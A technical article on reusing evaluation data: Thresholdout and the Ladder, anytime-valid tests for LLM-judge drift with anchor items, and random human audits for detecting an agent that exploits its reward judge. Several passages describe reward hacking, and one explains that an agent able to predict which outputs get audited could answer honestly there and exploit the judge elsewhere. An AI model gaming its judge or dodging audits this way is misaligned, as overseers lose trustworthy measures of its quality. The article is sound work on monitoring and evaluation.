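3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus noise and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The required holdout size n grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with √B, where B is the number of times the learner gets a misleading answer from the training data. A learner can therefore ask a number of questions exponential in n, provided that B stays below about n².

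Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. An analyst selected 500 attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined them into a classifier. On an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. With Thresholdout, the measured accuracy stayed close to 50%. In a second test, 20 attributes did predict the label, and the analyst could still use them to build a good classifier.

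These experiments used less noise than the proof requires. With the theorem's constants, guaranteeing an error of 0.05 over 10,000 questions would take about 8 million holdout items, even with a budget of one. The experiments suggest that the method works at realistic holdout sizes, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

### The Ladder

A team that only wants to know its best result so far can use a simpler method, the Ladder, which stores the best score it has released. If a new candidate's score on the hidden set is better than the stored score by more than a margin η, the Ladder rounds the new score to a multiple of η and releases it. Otherwise it releases the old score again.

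Blum and Hardt prove the Ladder's guarantee by counting the possible histories of released scores. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and each released improvement must be at least the margin η, so the released score can improve at most about 1/η times. A list of when those improvements came and what the new scores were describes everything a competitor has seen, and for k submissions it takes about (1/η) · log(k/η) bits. A smaller margin makes the released scores more precise but allows more possible histories. For a test set of n examples, the best margin is about ((log k)/n)^(1/3), apart from constants, and the error is about the same size.

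The Ladder's error is about 0.1 for n = k = 10,000, the same as with calibrated noise. At a million questions its error is only 0.11, while the error with calibrated noise rises to 0.32. The error grows slowly because the Ladder gives no separate estimate for candidates that fail to improve on the best score. This makes it suitable for choosing checkpoints but not for detecting a decline, because the released score can never fall.

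Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its margin from a significance test. In their simulated majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, it kept the bias within the range expected from chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder therefore did little harm there, but the ordinary leaderboard showed almost no overfitting for it to correct.

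Other attacks do succeed. Zheng raised a score on the self-adjusting version by changing two answers at a time. The significance test sets a tiny margin when two submissions are almost identical, so an improvement on two questions passes. A fixed margin prevents this, but Zheng calculates that a precision of 0.01 then requires about a million items. The error bound also grows with the cube root of the number of accounts a competitor controls. A team has the same problem if it runs several training experiments with separate Ladders on the same evaluation set and lets each experiment learn from the others.

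Small evaluation sets are especially easy to overfit. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) attacked a regression version of the Ladder using about 40 leaderboard samples and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. In each round, they searched the features and added the one that produced the last released improvement. After ten rounds, leaderboard error had fallen to about 0.4, while the expected error on new data was about 1.

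### Does ordinary reuse cause overfitting?

Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring than these attacks. When researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks, accuracy dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images and little to overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting.

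Blum and Hardt suggest that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. This explanation is less reassuring for an agent trained directly on evaluation scores, because its updates respond to every small difference in score.

Allouah and Duchi show that the Ladder's protection also weakens when an evaluation has several criteria, such as accuracy, safety and style. A candidate can be the best under one weighting of the criteria but not under another, which means that many more candidates cause a release. The required test set size grows with log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k if the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k.

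Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. When the leaderboard released the results of every candidate that no earlier candidate had dominated across the criteria, the attacker ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard released only new records on one overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. They do not establish how often normal development encounters this weakness.

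### How much does an alarm reveal?

The counting argument for the Ladder is an example of a description-length bound. Suppose a procedure can produce N different records and, for any fixed record, the evaluation set misleads the next step with probability at most β. Dwork and colleagues show that this probability is at most Nβ when the record depends on the evaluation set. The proof adds up the N individual probabilities and makes no assumption about how the learner uses the record.

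A hidden monitor can keep N very small if it reveals only the time of a single alarm. Suppose it checks an agent T times. The alarm can come at any check or never, so there are at most T + 1 possible transcripts. For T = 1,000, the transcript contains about 10 bits of information. If an agent's training doesn't depend on the hidden set, about 740 tasks are enough to estimate its accuracy to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the team develops the agent after seeing the transcript, Hoeffding's inequality with an extra factor of 1,001 for the possible transcripts requires about 2,100 tasks.

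Until the alarm, the hidden set has no influence on training, because the monitor has given the same response at every check. The agent is the same as it would have been without a monitor, so the T tests are equivalent to tests fixed in advance, and a Bonferroni correction controls the false-alarm probability. This assumes that the hidden tasks don't appear in the training data and that nobody looks at the scores used to trigger the alarm.

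Allowing more alarms requires a larger evaluation set. Five alarms in 1,000 checks give about 8 trillion possible transcripts, which raises the requirement to about 6,700 tasks. Publishing the score to two decimal places at every check allows 101 values each time, and the same bound then requires about 920,000 tasks.

When an evaluation set's scores are used in training, every step leaks information about the answers. A batch of 64 pass-or-fail scores can reveal up to 64 bits, and the answers to 1,000 yes/no tasks contain at most 1,000 bits, so 16 batches could in principle reveal all the answers. After that, a high score on those tasks would not show that the agent can solve new ones. The team should therefore use separate tasks for reward and monitoring.

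*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same counting to systems that propose changes to themselves. Its method, REUSE, compares each proposed version with the current one on a fixed evaluation set, and the system learns only which version, if any, to adopt. With K proposals per round, there are C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ possible histories with p adoptions before round t, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the adoption rounds. REUSE divides a total error probability of α among all possible histories, so the chance of ever adopting a version that isn't a real improvement is at most α.

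The evidence needed for adoption rises as the number of histories grows. Suppose there are 10,000 tasks and eight proposals per round, α is 5%, and the old and new versions give different results on 10% of tasks. Sun and colleagues' formula gives the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect as about 1.2 percentage points in the first round and 3.1 points in round 100 after five adoptions.

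In the REUSE experiments, a language model proposed changes to a classifier over 200 rounds. None of REUSE's adoptions were false, compared with up to 20.7% under other methods, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best of them. The guarantee therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, but the small difference also suggests that false adoptions did little harm on this task.

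### What the sample represents

All of these results ensure that an average over the evaluation set is close to the population average of the same quantity, but they don't make that quantity a good measure of quality. In the two-behaviour model with a penalty, the settled agent's mean judge score is 0.84 on both training prompts and hidden prompts from the same source, although its true quality is 0.28. Because the two averages match, Thresholdout would usually return the training average without using any of its budget. Scoring a hidden set with the same judge can therefore reveal that an agent has memorised its training prompts, but not that it exploits the judge.

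Tasks with answers that people have checked avoid this problem because the score measures correctness. They remain useful as the agent changes, since each new version attempts the tasks again. But they cover only work whose correct answer a team can write down in advance. An agent could solve all of them and still exploit the judge on essays or open-ended advice.

For open-ended work, the team might instead store outputs with human labels. These outputs represent the policy that produced them, and adding noise or keeping them secret doesn't make them represent a later policy. The team can still use them as an anchor set to detect changes in the judge, but it needs fresh samples of the current agent's outputs to measure that agent's quality.

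## Can frozen human-labelled items show whether the judge has changed?

A team that uses a judge through a provider's API may not know when the provider changes the judge. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 such services for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider they contacted confirmed a change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. This check needs no human labels, but it can't show whether a change affects the judge's scores. An anchor set can show this because the current judge re-scores items whose original scores the team already has.

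*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors to identify the cause of an alarm. When scores on current outputs fall, either the outputs have got worse or the judge has become harsher, and the method is meant to distinguish between the two. Li designed it for companies that monitor a product and calls the source of the outputs the "system", which in a training run would be the agent.

### Two tests and a guard window

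Before monitoring begins, the team sets aside k items with human labels, and the judge scores each of them. The anchor test then works as follows:

1. At every ρ-th position in the live stream, the team draws one anchor at random and the current judge scores it again.
2. The team computes the gap between this judge score y and the human label h, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1: g = (y − h + 1)/2.
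3. It compares g with q₀, the mean gap over all the anchors at the start. One bet multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(q₀ − g), which grows if the judge has become harsher. A second bet reverses the sign and grows if the judge has become more lenient.

For example, if q₀ is 0.55 and the judge now gives 0.40 to an anchor that people scored 0.50, then g is 0.45 and a stake of 1 multiplies the first bet's wealth by 1.1. With R separate scoring criteria there are 2R bets, and the test raises an alarm when any bet's wealth reaches 2R/α. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α. With five criteria and α = 10%, the threshold is 100.

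A second betting test monitors the live stream and raises an alarm if the mean judge score for some criterion and topic falls more than 0.05 below its original level. A cheap judge scores every item, and the main judge scores only a random sample to save money.

A rule combines the two alarms, using a guard window of W items:

- **None:** neither test has raised an alarm.
- **Judge:** the anchor test has raised an alarm, and the live test either hasn't, or did so no more than W items earlier.
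- **System:** the live test has raised an alarm, and the anchor test hasn't done so within the next W items.

If the judge and the system have both changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because scores from a changed judge can't show that the outputs got worse. A real decline would then go undiagnosed until the team recalibrates the live test.

### What an anchor alarm identifies

An anchor's gap depends only on the stored item, its label and the current judge, so no change in the agent can affect it. Li proves that if only the system changes, the probability of a "judge" verdict is at most α, whatever the width of the guard window. The result also holds during training, because the team draws anchors at random and an unchanged judge gives them the same average gap whatever the agent has learned from earlier scores.

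The human labels are not what makes this work. The same labels enter g and q₀, so they cancel in the average:

average of g − q₀ = (mean current judge score − mean original judge score)/2.

A team could therefore detect a judge change by comparing old and new scores for the same unlabelled items. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this kind of comparison on essays scored on a 1,000-point scale. All five judge replacements shifted the mean score, by 19 to 133 points. A paired test on 20 re-scored essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four largest shifts, but the 19-point shift required about 100 essays.

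The paired comparison is also more efficient. In Sunkavalli's data, the difference between two versions' scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points. For the difference between judge and human scores, the standard deviation was roughly 150 to 180 points, calculated from the reported errors. The number of re-scorings needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so pairing would cut that number by more than half. Human labels become useful after the alarm, when the team wants to know whether the new judge agrees with people more or less than the old one did.

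Li treats q₀ as exact because the original scores are stored. It was exact in the experiments, which replayed stored scores, but a live judge may score the same item differently each time. Chauvin and colleagues found that even the probabilities behind a model's output vary between identical requests. If repeated scores for an item have a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean original score of 200 anchors has a standard error of about 0.007. If the judge–human difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, an error of that size would cause a false alarm after about 7,400 re-scorings with a well-chosen bet. At one anchor per five outputs, that is fewer than 600 batches of 64. Scoring each anchor several times at the start reduces the error, and testing for a shift larger than a small margin prevents the false alarm.

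### The race between the tests

The guarantee covers only one of the two possible mistakes. Li's conclusion claims that the method limits how often a judge change is blamed on the system, but the theorem limits the reverse error. When the judge becomes harsher, scores on current outputs fall too, so both tests can raise an alarm. The verdict is wrong if the live test does so more than W items before the anchor test:

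P(system | the judge changed) = P(τ_live + W < τ_anchor),

where τ is the time of each alarm. Nothing keeps this probability below α. It falls if the team re-scores anchors more often or widens the guard window. It rises if the team makes the live test more sensitive, because that test then reacts sooner to the altered judge. A wider window costs no money, but the team has to wait longer before it can trust a "system" verdict.

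Li also claims that a larger anchor set speeds up the anchor test. The proof doesn't support this, because the team re-scores one anchor at a time however many it has stored. A larger set mainly improves the estimate of how the judge has changed on average.

### The experiments

Li used two public datasets with human ratings: HelpSteer2, which contains assistant responses, and TL;DR, which contains summaries. Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change was introduced at item 300. Li ran each condition 60 times. In the main configuration, the judge scored 30% of live items and re-scored one of 200 anchors every five items. This cost about 64% as much as using the main judge on everything. Both tests used an α of 10%.

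One judge change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by up to about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method returned "judge" in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, with typical delays of 498 and 555 items, or about 100 and 111 re-scorings. Li's separate comparison of detectors lists only 58 successes on HelpSteer2, which suggests that two of the 60 alarms came before the change. No run attributed the change to the system, but this was largely guaranteed because the live test reacts only to falling scores and the new judge raised them.

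A harder test used the same judge model with a prompt telling it to "reserve 4 for flawless work" and to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered scores on most criteria, by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. The outputs also got worse in half of the 120 runs on each dataset.

| Guard window | "System" verdicts, HelpSteer2 | "System" verdicts, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
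| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Seven of the ten remaining "system" verdicts came from runs in which the outputs had got worse, so those verdicts were incomplete rather than wrong. TL;DR did better because its larger shift triggered the anchor test sooner, with a typical delay of 205 items compared with 370.

The method failed when it re-scored anchors too rarely. Li simulated a judge that scored 0.25 lower and used 50 anchors, re-scoring one every 20 items. With a guard window of 50, the method gave the wrong verdict, "system", in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR. The main configuration with the same guard window gave that verdict in 0 and 6 runs, respectively. The frequency of re-scoring probably explains most of the difference. In a separate sweep with 200 anchors on HelpSteer2, the typical delay under the stricter prompt rose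 from 430 items when one anchor was re-scored every five items to 830 when one was re-scored every 20.

When only the outputs got worse, the method correctly returned "system" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It wrongly attributed the change to the judge in two runs on each dataset.

These results come from a single-author preprint and need independent confirmation. Li describes the TL;DR result at the widest guard as 240 correct runs out of 240, but the results table lists 120. The 60 runs in each condition draw on the same stored scores for about 1,500 items, so they show how reliably the method detects these particular judge changes, not how it would handle others.

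### A rolling z-test and Page–Hinkley on the same scores

Li also ran two older detectors on the sequence of anchor gaps. The first was a z-test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level after every re-scoring. The second was Page–Hinkley, with a threshold set on 60 separate unchanged streams so that about 10% of them would raise a false alarm. In each table cell, the first figure is for HelpSteer2 and the second is for TL;DR.

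| Detector | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected the lenient judge | Detected the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The z-test has the fault described earlier, since it repeats a fixed-level test about 240 times per stream. It raised an alarm in every run with a judge change, but 16 of the 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 and 10 of the 60 on TL;DR came before the change, and a team using the test could not tell these false alarms from the correct ones.

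Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms, but it detected the lenient judge on HelpSteer2 no more often than it raised false alarms. One likely reason is that its baseline is a running mean. The judge changed after 60 re-scorings and 180 more followed, so by the end of the stream three-quarters of the values in the mean came from the new judge. A CUSUM detector with a fixed baseline would avoid this problem, but Li didn't test one.

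### Judge changes that the average gap misses

A judge can change a lot while its average score barely moves. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Gemma judge was harsher than the old one by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. On average it was 0.11 harsher, which was not clearly different from zero. A test of the mean gap would probably miss this change, but an agent trained against the new judge would have a much stronger incentive to avoid weak answers.

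The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score and could hardly distinguish good proposals from bad ones. Its average score moved by 0.45 standard deviations, but that shift alone does not reveal this more serious problem. The same judge still separated good from bad in a set of code reviews, so anchors from one kind of work may not reveal a failure in another. To detect such changes, a team could add a bet on how far each anchor's score moves in either direction, compared with the ordinary variation between repeated scores.

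Li's anchor test also pools all topics, so it is less able to detect a judge change confined to one topic. Suppose the judge becomes 0.12 harsher on programming answers, which make up a sixth of the anchors, and gaps between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The pooled average moves by 0.02, and by the first-order formula the test needs about 920 re-scorings to reach a threshold of 100. The live test checks each topic separately, so it would probably raise an alarm thousands of items earlier, and the verdict would be "system".

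Li chose pooling because separate tests leave fewer anchors for each topic and require a higher threshold. But delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. If the team ran the pooled test and six topic tests together, with the threshold raised from 100 to 700, it would detect the programming change after about 220 re-scorings. Detecting a change of 0.12 across all topics would take about 36 re-scorings instead of 26.

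### Stale labels and leaked anchors

Human standards can change while the labels stay fixed. Li warns that this makes an anchor alarm harder to interpret as a judge change. Because the labels cancel, however, outdated labels can't cause an alarm by themselves. They matter when the team decides how to respond to an alarm. If the team now prefers short answers and has updated the judge to match, the old labels will make the new judge look less accurate than it is until the team relabels the anchors.

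Leakage into the judge's training data is more harmful than leakage into the agent's. An agent that has seen the anchors can't alter the stored outputs, but a judge trained on the anchors may reproduce their labels while scoring other outputs differently. The gap would then make the judge look accurate, and later changes in the judge might not show up on the memorised items. This could easily happen when a team retrains its judge on all the human labels it has.

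Zhang and Yang found that a newer Qwen judge could identify 29% of their test items, compared with 12% for its predecessor. Scores for the identified items also shifted more between versions, but those items were older and of higher quality, which may explain the difference. Sunkavalli looked for memorised essays and found none, but describes the check as weak. Keeping the anchors private reduces the risk that the judge has already seen them. Anchors also stop being an independent measure of accuracy if the team repeatedly adjusts the judge until the anchor gap closes, as with any reused evaluation set.

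### When the judge stays the same

Li did not train an agent against the judge. Instead, Li made the outputs worse by replacing items in one topic with stored responses that the main judge had scored low and the cheap judge had scored high. This selection ensured that the decline would show in the main judge's scores, whereas an agent that exploits its judge makes outputs worse while their scores rise.

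In the two-behaviour model with a penalty, the judge's scores for the anchors stay the same while the agent learns to exploit the judge, so the anchor gap doesn't move. The live test checks only for falling scores, and the live scores don't fall. Both null hypotheses are therefore true, and with an α of 10% for each test, the verdict is "none" with a probability of at least 80%. If the live test also checked for rising scores, it would return "system" whether the agent was exploiting the judge or improving.

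Including examples of the exploit among the anchors doesn't change this. The judge overrated them at the start as well, so the error is already part of q₀. A person could notice the error by looking at the gaps for individual anchors, but the test detects only change.

Anchors can also mislead the team when someone repairs the judge. In the same model, correcting the judge's score for exploits from 0.9 to 0.2 sharply lowers the mean score on current outputs. But only about two of 200 anchors from the initial policy are exploits, so the mean anchor score falls by 0.007. The live test raises an alarm almost at once, while the anchor test would need thousands of re-scorings to detect the change, so the verdict is wrongly "system" at any practical guard width. The team could prevent this by labelling some of the agent's recent outputs and adding them to the anchor set before the judge changes.

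The literature uses "judge drift" for both problems. *PromptOps* (2026) defines it as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human evaluation as the cases change. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly warns that, in training, accuracy on a fixed benchmark can be misleading when the agent's outputs differ from the benchmark's.

A changing agent doesn't always exploit its judge. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared its reward with an answer key on all 25,600 outputs from each training run. Over 100 steps, the reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, with no sign of exploitation. With a fixed judge, an anchor set would have given the same result whether or not the agent had learned to exploit the reward. Comparison with the answer key could reveal the difference because the key covered the agent's current outputs.

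## Can random human audits expose a judge that is being exploited?

Random human audits can expose exploitation because they use the agent's current outputs, whereas an anchor set can't because its items come from an earlier version of the agent. The team picks outputs at random, has people score them carefully, and subtracts each human score from the judge's score. In the two-behaviour model, this gap is 0 for an honest output and 0.7 for an exploiting one, so its mean reaches 0.56 at the exploited equilibrium, where 80% of outputs are exploits. If the agent had really improved, the human scores would have risen with the judge's and the gap would have stayed near zero.

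### Why the outputs must be current

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them to correct all its later verdicts takes fewer human labels than repeated audits, but the correction can make the estimate worse when the agent exploits the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones in a hand-labelled sample. If it later accepts a share p of outputs, the corrected share of good outputs is (p − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1). Now suppose only 30% of the agent's outputs are good and the rest are exploits, which the judge accepts 80% of the time. It accepts 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 83% of all outputs, and the correction raises this to 91%, even further from the true 30%.

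*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) derives the size of this bias for any change in a judge's error rates. In its partly synthetic comparison of four agents, corrected success rates were wrong by up to 0.245, and the correction never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Estimates from random audits had a bias below 0.003. The paper also cites an earlier analysis in which three judges of web-browsing agents recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18–48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and length may not be the cause of the drop.

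*PromptOps* shows more directly that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people. Language-model judges rated conversations with shopping chatbots on a five-point scale, and the experimenters periodically revised the judge's prompt using human ratings of the same conversations. After the 214th of 500 items, they abruptly changed the mix of conversations. They made no revision between items 163 and 265, so the same model used the same prompt just before and just after the change. Anchor scores would therefore not have moved. But on one type of stream, the judge's median error rose in 10 of 12 configurations, in the worst case from 0.34 to 1.04 points.

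The later conversations were not necessarily harder to judge, because for one of the two judge models, the reported improvements imply that the original prompt's error fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 at the same point. The revised prompts may have become too specialised to earlier feedback, although the experiments don't establish this. The experimenters also created the shift, whereas an agent in training creates its own by moving towards outputs that the judge overrates.

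### Why the test stays valid while the agent learns

The null hypothesis is that the current policy's mean gap never exceeds a tolerance ε. The team starts with a wealth of 1 and repeats these steps:

1. The agent produces an output, and the judge gives it a score S.
2. The team sets a probability π of auditing this output. It may use anything it knows by then, including the output and its score.
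3. The team draws a random number to decide whether to audit.
4. If it audits, people give a score H and the team multiplies its wealth by 1 + (λ/π)(S − H − ε). Otherwise, its wealth stays the same.

Fix the past, the output and the score that people would give it. The audit happens with probability π, so the expected factor is

1 + π · (λ/π)(S − H − ε) = 1 + λ(S − H − ε).

The audit probability cancels. Averaging over the outputs the current policy could produce gives 1 + λ(Δ − ε), where Δ is the policy's mean gap. Under the null, Δ is at most ε, so expected wealth never rises and, by the betting argument, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This holds even if the agent has learned from every earlier audit, because learning can change Δ but the audit probability cancels for any policy. As before, λ must be predictable, and it can't exceed the smallest audit probability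 divided by 1 + ε, or a badly underrated output could make the wealth negative.

The cancellation requires choosing outputs for audit at random after they have been produced. If the agent could tell in advance which outputs people would read, it could answer those honestly and exploit the judge on the rest, and every audited gap would be zero. Auditing every hundredth output carries this risk, as does using a random seed that the training code can read. Every output must also have a nonzero chance of being audited. A team that audits only outputs with low judge scores would never see an exploit that scores 0.9, and reweighting could not correct for that.

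Like judge scores, gaps tend to be similar for outputs to the same prompt. Auditing at most one randomly chosen output per batch avoids this problem. With batches of 64 outputs, auditing one output from each of 64% of the batches means auditing 1% of all outputs.

Ameur and colleagues use the same cancellation to build a confidence sequence for an agent's success rate. Their theorem requires that rate to stay constant, so it doesn't cover an agent in training. Testing a limit on the gap doesn't require a constant rate. They simulated 200 streams of 3,000 outputs and recomputed the intervals after each output. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every step in only 53.5% of streams, compared with 99.5% for the confidence sequence.

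### How many audits are enough?

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the team audits every output with the same probability, and the stake λ/π is 0.5. An audited exploit multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 1.325, and an audited honest output multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.975. If q is the exploiting share, the logarithm of the wealth grows per audit by an average of

q · log 1.325 + (1 − q) · log 0.975.

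The alarm sounds when this logarithm reaches log 20, or about 3.0. At an 80% share, it grows by an average of 0.220 per audit, so about 14 audits are enough.

| Exploiting share | Mean gap | Audits needed | Outputs at a 1% audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.56 | 14 | 1,400 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 23 | 2,300 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 83 | 8,300 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 560 | 56,000 |
| 5% | 0.035 | no alarm due | no alarm due |

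With batches of 64, detection takes about 22 batches at an 80% share and 875 at 10%. At 5% the mean gap is within the tolerance, so the null is true and any alarm would be false. The null becomes false at a share of about 7.1%, but with a stake of 0.5 the test's wealth shrinks in the long run unless the share is above 8.3%. A team that wants to detect small shares needs a smaller stake or, better, a lower tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.02, detecting a 10% share takes about 150 audits instead of 560.

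Variation in human scores makes small gaps much harder to detect. If the scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.2, detection at an 80% share still takes about 14 audits. But at a 10% share, a stake of 0.5 barely makes a profit, and even a well-chosen stake of about 0.25 needs around 1,200 audits.

These figures also assume that exploitation is already under way when the betting starts. If 200 audits are done first while exploits make up 1% of outputs, the wealth shrinks to about 0.01, and the alarm then takes 34 more audits at an 80% share. An e-detector avoids this loss. Suppose the team sets its average run length to 1,000 audits and uses it from the start of the penalised two-behaviour run, where each time unit lasts 100 batches. Based on the expected growth in wealth, the alarm would come at about time 15. By then exploits make up 20% of outputs and true quality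 has dropped from 0.60 to 0.52, but without an alarm it would keep falling to 0.28.

### Choosing which outputs to audit

Because the audit probability cancels, the team can audit suspicious outputs more often. In the 10% case, it could audit outputs that score above 0.8 with probability 2.8% and all others with probability 0.8%, which still averages 1%. With the largest safe stake, the alarm then comes after about 29,000 outputs instead of 56,000. If high scores are unrelated to exploitation, the test is slower but still valid.

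Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, learn the audit probabilities as the labels come in. Their method audits an output more often when earlier labels suggest that the human verdict is hard to predict, and never goes below a fixed minimum probability. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, it needed about 870 human labels to estimate the mean human label with an interval of width 0.10, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. Their analysis assumes a stream of independent items from one distribution, so the 21% saving may not carry over to a changing agent. The gain from adaptive auditing can also be small. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, auditing everything at the same rate gave only 7.7% more variance than the ideal allocation.

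Auditing a single topic can help much more. Suppose exploits make up 80% of programming answers but occur nowhere else, and programming accounts for a tenth of prompts. The overall mean gap is then 0.056. Random audits of all outputs would need about 5,600 labels to detect it, even with the best stake, while audits of programming answers alone would need 14.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* gives rules for this kind of search. Its null hypothesis is that every subgroup above a minimum size meets a performance threshold. The auditor must fix the threshold, the minimum subgroup size, the error level and a search budget in advance. The auditor may then choose each subgroup based on all earlier results, change the bets against the null hypothesis and stop at any time, but must draw cases at random within the chosen subgroup. If every subgroup meets the threshold,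 no sequence of choices makes the bets profitable in expectation.

One of the experiments audited a language-model system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with people 88% of the time overall, but its agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The threshold was 83%. An automated auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often without seeing the category labels. An auditor that sampled the worst category from the start and used the best stake would need about 17 labels.

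An auditor who is free to look for bad cases can't estimate average performance from them. If the auditor finds nothing, this shows only that this particular search failed, and the paper proves that no valid test can usefully support even that conclusion until the search budget is spent.

### Combining a few labels with many cheap scores

At a 1% audit rate, the team has 100 judge scores for every human score. Prediction-powered inference uses both. In its simplest form, it estimates mean human quality as

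mean judge score on all outputs − mean gap on audited outputs.

At the exploited equilibrium this gives 0.84 − 0.56 = 0.28, the correct value. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is bad, because the audits measure the judge's error on the same policy's outputs. It is also more precise than human labels alone if the judge's scores follow the human scores closely.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use this estimate to trigger an alarm in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. At each step, they estimate the deployed model's error rate from a few human labels and a larger number of labels predicted by a second model. They then apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's running-average test to these estimates. Before each step, they use past data to set the weight that the estimate gives to the predicted labels. Unlike monitoring without labels,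 the method needs no assumption about how accurate the second model is.

In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. When the experimenters gradually added noise to images, the average error passed the allowed limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled cases raised one at about step 800. A monitor without labels never raised an alarm. In a second test, a small language model received harder questions from step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labelled-only monitor at about step 530. Better predictions led to earlier alarms. The average time to an alarm was 450 steps with GPT-4.1 as the second model and 509 with a much smaller one.

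The cheap labels shortened the delay by 12% to 20%, which saved 30 to 40 human labels per alarm. Part of the long delay comes from testing a running average. The monitored models were fixed, and the experimenters chose the shifts.

An agent that exploits its judge creates a worse problem for this method. In the two-behaviour model, the outputs with the highest judge scores have the lowest human scores. When the exploiting share is 80%, the gap between judge and human scores has about three times the variance of the human score, so subtracting the mean gap makes the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. The best nonnegative weight on the judge's scores is zero. Predictions from a model the agent has not trained against could still help.

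### Auditors who are also misled

Every calculation so far depends on people recognising an exploit when they read it. An agent trained to get high scores from a judge may also get high scores from people, especially if the judge was trained on human preferences. A hurried reader can overrate a confident answer with invented sources as easily as a reward model can.

Audits can still expose exploitation when auditors miss some of the exploits. If the auditors overrate half of the exploits exactly as the judge does, the measured gap at an 80% exploit share falls from 0.56 to 0.28, and the alarm takes about 31 audits instead of 14. The test loses its power only when auditors miss about nine exploits in ten, because the measured gap then drops to about the tolerance. Auditors are more likely to catch a reasonable share of exploits if they can check things that the judge can't, such as whether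 a cited document supports a claim. They should also not see the judge's score before giving their own. To estimate how much ordinary auditors miss, the team can have experts rescore a random sample of the audited outputs.

More audits don't help if the auditors make the same mistakes as the judge. Ameur and colleagues assume that expert labels are correct, and no sampling design can test that assumption.

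### Harms too rare to sample

If one output in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, it takes about 3,000 random audits to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such output. At a 1% audit rate, that means 300,000 outputs. Even if each dangerous output has a gap of 0.7, together they raise the mean gap by only 0.0007, which is unlikely to trigger an alarm. The subgroup search above doesn't cover them either, because its experiments considered only subgroups that made up at least 5% of cases.

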